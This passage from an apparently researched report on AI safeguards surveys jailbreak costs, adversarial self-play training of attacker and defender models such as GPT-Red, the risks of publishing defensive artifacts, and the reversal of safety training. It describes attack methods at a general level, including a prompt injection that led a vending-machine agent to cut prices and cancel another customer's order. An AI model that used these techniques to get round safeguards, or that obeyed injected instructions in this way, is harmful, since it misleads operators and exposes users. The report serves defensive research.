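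It helps if the layers examine different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older pair of classifiers, which read questions and answers separately, with a newer classifier that reads each answer alongside its question. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, about half the rate. The exact ratio is uncertain because the newer system had only two, but its design can recognise coded answers that look harmless out of context.

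A second layer can also protect users when the first one fails. In October 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says one version rarely refused when its separate biological classifiers were turned off. Every version with the full production safeguards refused the task. These results come from a benchmark, so they don't show how well the layers would resist an attacker who kept adapting.

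A safety rewriter could be one of these layers, with filters after it to catch what it misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar combination of alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring, though that combination isn't built around a rewriter.

#### Updates after release

An attacker may adapt to a model's defenses, but the company hosting the model can then update it. After SecureBio reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the test, even without the separate classifiers. OpenAI did this before release, but companies can also update models already in use. The online rewriter built by Kaneko and colleagues makes such updates automatically during an attack.

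Updates can help honest users as well. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to the same biology questions over time. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A company can therefore correct a filter or rewriter that is too strict, but tests from a month ago may then no longer describe the system.

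In designing attacks for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted ideas from public jailbreaks instead of copying their exact wording, because they expected developers to have blocked the best-known versions. Developers gain only a temporary advantage if they block the wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

Some developers don't even block the wording of known jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks by low-skilled users succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area of harm FAR.AI tested.

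### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

Breaking the best-defended models now takes far more work than it did in 2024, at least for the most dangerous requests. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testing time needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies put the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found only a weak relationship between a model's capabilities and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credited the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards.

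Anthropic's tests show a similar improvement. Testers found four jailbreaks that got past its older classifiers and made the model answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. These took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found only one such jailbreak for the classifier that reads questions and answers together, and it took 100 hours. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, they found no jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers.

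Such a jailbreak may still exist. An intermediate version of the system also survived Anthropic's bounty programme, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

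Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46.2% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, all of these attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly revise an attack using the target's responses, because running them on every model and request would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The minimum of about $14,000 for those two models therefore applies only to someone searching with FAR.AI's fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker might pay less.

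More recent models still fail on individual requests. In tests published in November 2026, Gray Swan estimated the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% success rate would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But one success might get the attacker an answer to only one question. Someone who needs help with a long project would have to find a universal jailbreak or keep breaking the safeguards without getting banned.

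## Who gains when attacker and defender are trained together?

Attackers often beat published defences because those defences have stopped changing by the time anyone studies them. In self-play, an attacker and a defender train at the same time, each on what the other produces, so the defence keeps changing too. Experiments so far suggest that both sides gain. The defender becomes much harder to break with attacks like those it trained on, and usually somewhat harder with others. The attacker learns techniques that often work against models it never trained against.

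The attackers in these experiments are jailbreak generators or closely related systems. The defender is the target model itself, not a safety rewriter placed in front of it, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewriters.

### A game with a safe equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one to train a system called Self-RedTeam. The attacker writes a prompt *x*, the defender writes an answer *y*, and a judge gives the answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1. The defender tries to make the average reward, written E[*r*], as high as possible, and the attacker tries to make it as low as possible:

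min(attacker) max(defender) E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about this game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the players reach one, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sent. The proof assumes that unsafe answers score −1, that safe answers score zero or more, and that the defender can always refuse, which counts as safe. It goes like this:

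1. Suppose that a defender at equilibrium would answer some prompt unsafely.
2. An attacker who sent only that prompt would hold the average reward at −1, the lowest possible.
3. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must be at least as good for the attacker, so the average reward at equilibrium is also −1.
4. The defender could then gain by refusing everything, which scores at least zero. So this wasn't an equilibrium after all.

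### Why the theorem doesn't make models safe

The proof relies on refusal as a fallback, and a model that refused every request would satisfy the theorem's conclusion. "Safe" also means only that the judge rates the answer safe, so the theorem does not rule out harmful answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers a prompt with safe, useful text scoring 1 on 60% of attempts and with unsafe text scoring −1 on the other 40%. Its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Because that average is above zero, the proof doesn't rule out this behavior, but an attacker who asked a few times would probably get an unsafe answer.

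Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Training can instead cycle. If the attacker has two disguises, and the defender forgets how to recognise one whenever it learns the other, the attacker can keep switching between them indefinitely. The actual training also adds rewards that aren't zero-sum, for using the right format and for keeping the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on which strategies each side may use, and argue that strong enough penalties bring the result close to the equilibrium of the restricted game.

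In practice, a defender can seem close to equilibrium against the attacker it trained with and still be far from safe against other attacks. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreaks written in advance, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success against four models that already had safety training from 68–87% to 21–54%.

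### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as an attack, then answers the attack under a different instruction. In each role, the model reasons before writing, and the other role receives only the finished text. Half of the 26,000 training requests are harmless. The attacker also gets a reward for making the defender refuse a harmless request, because otherwise the defender could win every round by refusing.

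A single model that gets opposite rewards in its two roles could easily learn mostly from whichever role is winning. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues compare attacks only with other attacks, and answers only with other answers, when deciding which outputs to make more likely, a step they found critical.

Training both roles made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, and it increasingly changed what the original request asked for. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

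The benefit to the defender depended on the test. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 37% after self-play and 51% after training on the fixed set. Attacks from a collection of older public jailbreaks succeeded about 10% of the time after either method. The X-Teaming attack program still succeeded 66% of the time against the self-play model, down from 76% before training.

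### Two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

If the attacker wins whenever the defender gives a bad answer, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor useful help. Reversing every term in a safety rewriter's reward creates a similar problem. AdvGame instead swaps the two sides' goals between harmful and harmless requests. On a harmful request, the defender is rewarded for steering the user to something safe, and the attacker is rewarded if the defender complies. On a harmless request, the defender is rewarded for complying, and the attacker is rewarded if the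 defender holds back. Gibberish earns neither side much reward, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful.

AdvGame also has its judge pick the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one, because language models tend to be better at comparing answers than at scoring them consistently. It then trains the attacker and defender on these choices.

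Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame and Self-RedTeam on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last row. PAIR revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, and GCG uses the model's gradients to find character strings that jailbreak it.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks written in advance | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
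| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame did much better on every attack written in ordinary language. It did slightly worse on GCG, which uses unreadable strings that AdvGame's training deliberately excludes. The last row uses harmless requests that look harmful. AdvGame lowered the share of these requests answered much more for a Llama model, from 99% before training to 70% after.

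The table is a poor test of whether two models are better than one, because the methods differed in many other ways. AdvGame's runs could use up to 768 GPU hours each, while Self-RedTeam's took roughly 8 to 16 on the same type of chip. AdvGame also used a much larger judge. A version of AdvGame closer to Self-RedTeam, which kept two models but used ordinary scores and GRPO, had an attack success rate of 22.3% on WildJailbreak.

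Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of AdvGame one at a time. When the attacker learned only to use the right format and never got better at attacking, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Asking the judge for separate scores instead of comparisons raised the rate to 30.8%. AdvGame normally generates its training text with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes, and removing this raised the rate to 49.5%. Much of AdvGame's success therefore came from stable training and a judge that was harder to fool, while the improving attacker contributed less.

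### Keeping the contest even

Models learn little from self-play if one side always wins. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the defender dominates if both models start untrained, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. One-sided results are especially harmful with GRPO, the training algorithm used in the paper, because it needs attempts with different scores to learn from.

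Their remedy is to train the attacker alone first, then alternate between the two models, with ten training steps each. Each model's reward has several parts, which they rescale separately so that none dominates. Over three runs, average attack success on WildJailbreak was 22% with the full method and 32% when the attacker started untrained. Results without the initial attacker training varied so much between runs that the size of its benefit is uncertain.

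A stronger attacker produced a safer defender. The original 7-billion-parameter model gave in to 86% of WildJailbreak's attacks. Training against an attacker of the same size cut this to 32%, and training against one twice as large cut it to 21%. The larger attacker also made the defender more suspicious, however: it answered 89% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 96% after training against the smaller one. (Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defender with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame using figures copied from the AdvGame paper, but the original model's scores differ between the papers, so the rankings aren't reliable.)

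In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though the defender kept learning. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's wording varied didn't solve the problem, because different words can express the same strategy. The researchers think this is why their defender remained weaker against unfamiliar styles of jailbreak.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge, so that the attacker and defender can't keep exploiting a fixed set of the judge's mistakes. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is safe and helpful, which fits the assumptions of Self-RedTeam's theorem well. The attacker faces several defenders and loses reward when its attacks resemble its earlier successes. Training raised the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B from 22% to 68% and cut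 the largest defender's failure rate on one jailbreak benchmark from 32% to 5%.

The judge is trained on labels chosen by a vote among several other models, so it can learn errors that most of them share. Tan and colleagues report steady gains in its accuracy, but their test set includes only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the hard cases.

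### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play on a far larger scale to train GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, their best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 products. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions and using tools.

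Most of the scenarios came from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its agents, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. One round of training works as follows:

1. The training program chooses a task, along with its files and conversation so far, and a defender to attempt it.
2. It chooses a place for the attack, usually the output of one of the defender's tools, and a goal, such as leaking private data.
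3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, studies the responses and revises its work. It then submits one final attack, and the practice attempts don't count.
4. Automated checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from there.
6. Graders check whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task.
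7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The practice attempts in step 3 make GPT-Red more like a human tester than like a model that produces a single rewrite for scoring. In a test with an attacker that had no special training, revising attacks in sequence worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of attempts.

#### Checking that attacks are valid

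GPT-Red can change only a single tool response or a small set of unimportant files. Programs and language models check that each attack obeys this limit, and sometimes that it has the right format or length. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues add two filters. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

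The checks didn't remove every shortcut. In tasks with conflicting instructions, OpenAI's attackers often exploited ambiguous wording to get a reasonable answer marked as a failure. Such attacks teach the defender to satisfy a grader more than to resist an attacker, though they can still reveal badly written rules.

#### A population of defenders

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, chosen partly because they resisted different attacks. No single attack beats all of them, so the attacker has to find what works on each one. When an early version was trained against nine fixed defenders, attacks that succeeded on one didn't always work on the other eight.

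Past versions of the attacker and defender can provide similar variety. *CoER* (2026), a study of self-play for prompt injection, kept both in the game. Its attacker succeeded 66% of the time against the original model, compared with 63% when the study kept only past attackers and 58% when it kept only past defenders. These figures come from a single run. The effect on the defender was small compared with that of a later round of supervised training, which cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 26% to 0.2%.

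### How much GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 improved

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but the target came from the same family as the models it had trained against.

Training explains only part of that gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and much better once it could practise on the target. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of practice attempts. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two models did similarly well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

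GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one simulated agent to another (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

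OpenAI did all this mainly to make GPT-5.6 safer. Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. So GPT-5.6 wasn't one of the defenders in the self-play, and it learned from an attacker that had stopped changing. Earlier OpenAI models had trained on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way.

Wallace and colleagues split one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often the attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding for testing. On these tests, GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender rose to between just over 50% and 89%. Some of the remaining failures come from grading errors, which can stop any model from reaching 100%.

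Other results were better. GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, and the contest's original human attacks all failed. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that GPT-5.1 resisted only 5% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 96% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and that its ordinary abilities didn't suffer.

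Failure rates on held-out tests are much higher than 0.05%, as one would expect if much of the protection were specific to familiar attacks. The tests vary in difficulty and in how they count a failure, so one can't tell from these rates how much of the protection is specific. But GPT-5.6 also improved on whole classes of unseen tasks, which shows that it learned more than a list of known injections.

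### Does a strong attacker need a learning defender?

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to collapse onto one strategy. By contrast, successive versions of the self-play attacker got steadily better at beating defenders from every stage of training. If this holds generally, a good defender helps train a good attacker, so someone who wants a jailbreak generator benefits from access to strong defences as well as code and data.

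The evidence is limited, though, because Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the attackers trained alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues found something different when they trained an attacker against a fixed GPT-4.1. Over several turns of conversation, it succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it had not been trained against. Those models were small and fairly old, so they may have shared weaknesses that OpenAI's stronger defenders lack.

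Both findings fit the view that the defender has to be challenging, whether or not it learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because training against a relatively strong model produced attacks that transferred better. The attacker does seem to need practice of some kind. Against GPT-4.1, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 60% of HarmBench requests, and the version trained to attack succeeded on 91%. A version whose safety training had been reversed succeeded on 55%.

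### What GPT-Red's results don't cover

Self-RedTeam's theorem doesn't apply directly to GPT-Red, because the two sides' rewards often aren't exact opposites. In most prompt injection tasks, the defender has to both ignore the attack and finish its original job, so if it ignores the attack but fails at the job, neither side succeeds. The rewards are closer to opposites for jailbreaks, where a grader scores how close the answer is to the most harmful one possible, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

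Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, however, that GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks, and nearly all of the results above concern injection. OpenAI reports a separate effort on GPT-5.6's jailbreak defences, which used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence for self-play, since other safeguards and testing could explain it.

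### Who keeps the gains?

Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each safer model helps train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model safer. Attack success rates fell with each release they tested. However, OpenAI measured much of that progress with GPT-Red or related attackers, and each new model had trained on attacks from the same line. An attacker from a different line, or one trained against GPT-5.6 itself, would better test whether defence is improving faster than attack.

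The attacker's gains also extend to more models than the defender's. A defender's new resistance is in its weights, so it protects only people who use that version, whereas the attacker can attack any model it can query. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 11% of requests against the defender it trained with, but on 56% against the original Qwen model, which many people may still be running. When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks against models that hadn't been its targets, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

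The defender gets most of the benefit if the company that trains both models keeps the attacker private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and moves its users to the safer model. If the attacker leaks, or someone else trains a similar one, people still using older models are the most exposed, because those models didn't benefit from the training.

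## Do published defences make attacks cheaper?

Publishing a defence probably makes attacks take somewhat less work, but how much less depends on what the developer publishes. Publishing a strong trained attacker would save other people most of the work of building one. Publishing the weights of a defence that a company has deployed would let attackers practise against it in private. Collections of jailbreaks, general-purpose judges and written descriptions probably save much less work, because attackers already have good substitutes.

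All of these are defensive artifacts, meaning anything a developer produces while building a defence and could share. No published study seems to have measured how much effort an attack takes with and without one. Indirect evidence supports parts of this ranking, and the rest is based on reasoning alone.

### What an attacker pays for

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with a formula that comes down to this:

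cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

A candidate is one combination of jailbreaking techniques. The attacker tries it on many harmful requests to see whether it works reliably, and moves on to another if it doesn't. The formula applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so anyone else would also have to pay for setup.

The savings for an attacker depend on what is published. Training code reduces the setup work, while a trained attack model or a set of good examples reduces the number of candidates to try. With a private copy of the defence, each attempt is nearly free and nobody can ban the attacker.

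Attackers can also save a lot without any artifact. Timm and colleagues estimate that trying each candidate on a few requests before paying for a full test cuts the typical cost in one area of harm from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5, and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skill matters even more, since an experienced tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks at least 12 times as often as random ones.

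The table lists the artifacts by how much they would likely save an attacker, from most to least. The order of the last three is close to a guess.

| Artifact | What attackers can use instead | Likely saving | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a strong attacker | Ordinary models, or small attackers they train themselves | Large | Evidence on training scale and performance |
| Weights of a defence in use | Queries to the company's service | Large for strong defences, small for weak ones | Mostly reasoning, with some evidence on query numbers |
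| Training code and environments | Public algorithms and reward designs | Moderate | Mostly reasoning |
| Pairs of jailbroken and plain requests | Public attack programs and jailbreak collections | Small | One experiment that left out the examples |
| Judges and general guard models | Any capable language model | Small, except for expert judges | Evidence on accuracy |
| The written idea | Earlier papers | Small | Independent discoveries and one researcher's opinion |

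### A trained attacker

OpenAI's safety work produced GPT-Red. Anyone who obtained GPT-Red's weights could skip a training run about as large as those behind OpenAI's products, and wouldn't need to start from a model as capable as GPT-5.5. They might not need much skill either, since Wallace and colleagues found that a few examples or general strategic advice were enough to steer it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that attackers don't get access to its malicious capabilities.

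The saving would be largest for difficult attacks, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on easy ones.

Weaker attackers cost much less to build. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, training Self-RedTeam would cost under $50 and training AdvGame up to about $2,300. Publishing the weights of a small attacker would therefore save other people some time and expertise, but not much money.

### A private copy of the defence

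Davies found open-weight models much easier to jailbreak than closed ones, but being able to practise attacks on a private copy probably accounts for only part of the difference. People with a model's weights can also alter the model, and open models often run without the extra filters that companies put around closed ones.

Publishing a defence's weights helps attackers most when the defence is strong. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke typically failed within a few dozen queries, so practising offline would have saved attackers very few queries. The automated attack that beat leading filters from Anthropic and OpenAI took hundreds of thousands of queries. With the filters' weights, an attacker could make most of those attempts on their own hardware, where the companies' monitoring would not detect them.

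Keeping a filter private doesn't entirely stop people from copying it. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only their outputs. The copies matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in query fees.

Attackers look for the rare cases in which a filter fails, and a copy that usually behaves like the original may fail in different cases. A high matching rate is therefore weak evidence that attacks developed on the copy would work on the original, so having the original weights could save an attacker more than $85.

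A published safety rewriter is a useful practice target only if some company deploys it. Few companies seem to use rewriters, so for now publication saves attackers little work. An attacker would also still have to query a closed target model to see how it answers the rewrites. And a rewriter that keeps learning in use, like the one Kaneko and colleagues built, would gradually diverge from the published copy.

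### Training code and environments

The algorithms for training a jailbreak generator are public, and the hardware doesn't have to be exceptional. Kaneko and colleagues built their rewriters from small public models, one with 410 million parameters, and ran their experiments on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Having the code for a rewriter at this scale would save an attacker some programming.

Good environments are harder to replace. OpenAI built GPT-Red's environments from its own training tasks, and someone without those tasks would have to create new ones or train on a much narrower set.

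Researchers reuse published designs. Russinovich and colleagues, for example, reused SEMA's reward, but they didn't report how much work this saved. A configuration known to work could be as valuable as the design itself, because it would let others avoid failures like the unexplained collapse in Padmakumar and colleagues' training.

### Pairs of jailbroken and plain requests

Someone could train a model to turn plain requests into jailbreaks by swapping the inputs and outputs in Kaneko and colleagues' training pairs. This is the most direct way to reuse a defence for attack, because it needs no new data and no reward.

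But attackers can make such pairs themselves. Kaneko and colleagues took their harmful requests from a public dataset and produced the jailbreaks by running known attack methods against undefended models. Publishing the results mainly saves attackers the computing needed to rerun those attacks.

Without the training stage in which it learned from existing jailbreaks, Jailbreak-R1's average success rate was about nine percentage points lower. This gives a rough idea of how much examples help. One more published collection would probably add less, since attackers could already learn from older ones.

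Examples also go out of date as developers block well-known jailbreaks. Some developers don't block them, but their models are so weakly defended that they are easy to attack anyway.

### Judges and guard models

An attacker needs a judge to tell which attempts worked, but the judge doesn't have to be specialised. Timm and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small general-purpose model, three separate scoring tasks and counted a jailbreak only if the answer passed all three. These verdicts matched human labels 89% of the time. The judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

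If a judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attacker who needs only one will make about 31% more attempts on average. A judge that missed none would therefore save less than a quarter of the attempts, which is useful but much less than the savings from skill or from a quick first test.

A judge with expert knowledge could be far more useful to attackers. The people who labelled FAR.AI's examples weren't specialists in weapons or biology. They checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether its instructions would work. A judge that could tell a working weapon design from a plausible but flawed one would help attackers correct their designs, so publishing it could be dangerous even if nobody used it to train a jailbreak generator.

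### The written idea

The basic idea behind GPT-Red was public before OpenAI described it. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it from 2023, that also trained language models to attack and defend against each other. OpenAI added scale, a wider range of tasks and practical solutions to training problems.

The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's lead developers, as saying that training such an attacker from the idea is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". OpenAI published the method, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is believable because the training takes so much computing. The remark applies to attackers as strong as GPT-Red, and smaller teams have already trained weaker ones.

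Withholding an idea may not keep it secret for long. GPT-Red discovered a type of injection that imitates the target's reasoning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found it independently at about the same time.

A description of how a particular defence works could still help someone attack it. Nasr and colleagues gave their trained attacker part of the paper on RPO, but they didn't report how well the attacker would have done without it.

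### Emulated disalignment

Publishing a safety-trained model alongside its earlier version can also reveal what the safety training discouraged. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used this to make models more harmful without further training. They compared the probabilities the two versions gave each possible next word and pushed the output in the opposite direction to the safety training. They called the method emulated disalignment because it imitates the effect of training a model to be harmful.

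They tested it on four families of open models, using two automatic judges, and it produced the highest share of harmful answers in 43 of 48 comparisons. The table shows the average shares over a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. The models in the first two columns had been told to behave maliciously.

| Model family | Safety-trained model | Model before safety training | Similar method without the safety-trained model | Emulated disalignment |
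|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Zhou and colleagues say that their method doubles the harmfulness of the earlier models. On these averages, the increase ranges from 64% for Llama 1 to 110% for Alpaca, but part of it was possible without the safety-trained model. The last two columns give a better estimate of what publishing that model added, about 6 to 10 percentage points. This is one of the few direct comparisons of an attack with and without a published defence, although it measures harm rather than cost.

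#### Safer models, more harmful reversals

In a controlled test, Zhou and colleagues also gave copies of one model seven different strengths of safety training and then reversed each copy. Over most of the range, the safer the trained model was, the more harmful its reversal became. The reversals were more harmful than models that Zhou and colleagues had trained directly to be harmful.

The pattern did not hold at the strongest levels of safety training, where the reversed models tended to give very short answers, which limited the harm they could do. Direct training worked much better at those levels. So the experiment doesn't show that making a model safer always makes the reversed version more dangerous.

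#### Who could use it

Emulated disalignment needs the probability of every possible next word from both models, and in its basic form the two models must share a vocabulary. Companies don't normally give customers all of these probabilities for closed models, so in practice an attacker needs open weights. An attacker who has those can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, as GRP-Obliteration does. The method therefore probably saves attackers little effort today, but it is good evidence that a safety-trained model can contain information useful for an attack.

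Zhou and colleagues asked whether the method could work across different vocabularies and how developers could defend against it. There seems to be no direct replication or dedicated defence, but later work uses similar comparisons to make models safer:

- Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, transfer safe behaviour between models with different vocabularies by translating one model's word probabilities for the other. The vocabulary requirement may therefore be avoidable for attacks too, though they tested only a defence.
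- *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with its version before safety training and discourages words that the earlier version prefers. Against attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer, this cut the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%.

#### Would it work on a safety rewriter?

A rewriter published with its base model would meet the access requirements, because both sets of weights would be available and the two models would normally share a vocabulary. Nobody seems to have tried the reversal, and it would probably work badly.

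The main problem with reversing a rewriter's training is that it may contain little information about how to write a good jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues started with models that already gave many harmful answers, so safety training had plenty of harmful text to discourage. A small base model asked to rephrase a question rarely produces an effective jailbreak, so its training would have had few chances to make one less likely. Reversing that training could move the model away from clear, safe wording without moving it towards prompts that jailbreak the target model.

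The comparison would also mix safety with everything else the rewriter had learned. Most rewriters are trained by imitation before reinforcement learning, so reversing the whole difference from the base model could undo their ability to write clearly and stay on the user's subject. Publishing the model saved between the two stages would allow a comparison that excludes the effects of imitation, but not those of rewards for useful answers.

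The exact formula for the reversed policy also doesn't fit some rewriters well, because it assumes training with a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues used one, but IntentionReasoner leaves it out, and the main training objective of Kaneko and colleagues doesn't include one. A reversed rewriter might still be a useful starting point for training a jailbreak generator, but it probably wouldn't work well as one without further training.

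### What attackers can do without published defences

Some frontier models are so easy to jailbreak that artifacts could hardly make it easier. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. These results come from the FAR.AI study that Timm and colleagues describe, so they aren't separate evidence. Most of the 67 techniques in that study came from papers, code repositories and online communities. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, people could find the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

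FAR.AI's researchers had to adapt the ingredients and build tools to combine them before they had a working attack. But some malicious groups are apparently willing to learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Attackers who are content with an open model may not need a jailbreak generator at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two safeguards, SEAM and TAR, that developers can add to open models to stop people from retraining them for harm. Kuo and colleagues left retraining aside and used a known technique that edits out the internal signal associated with refusal. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

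| Version of the model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% |

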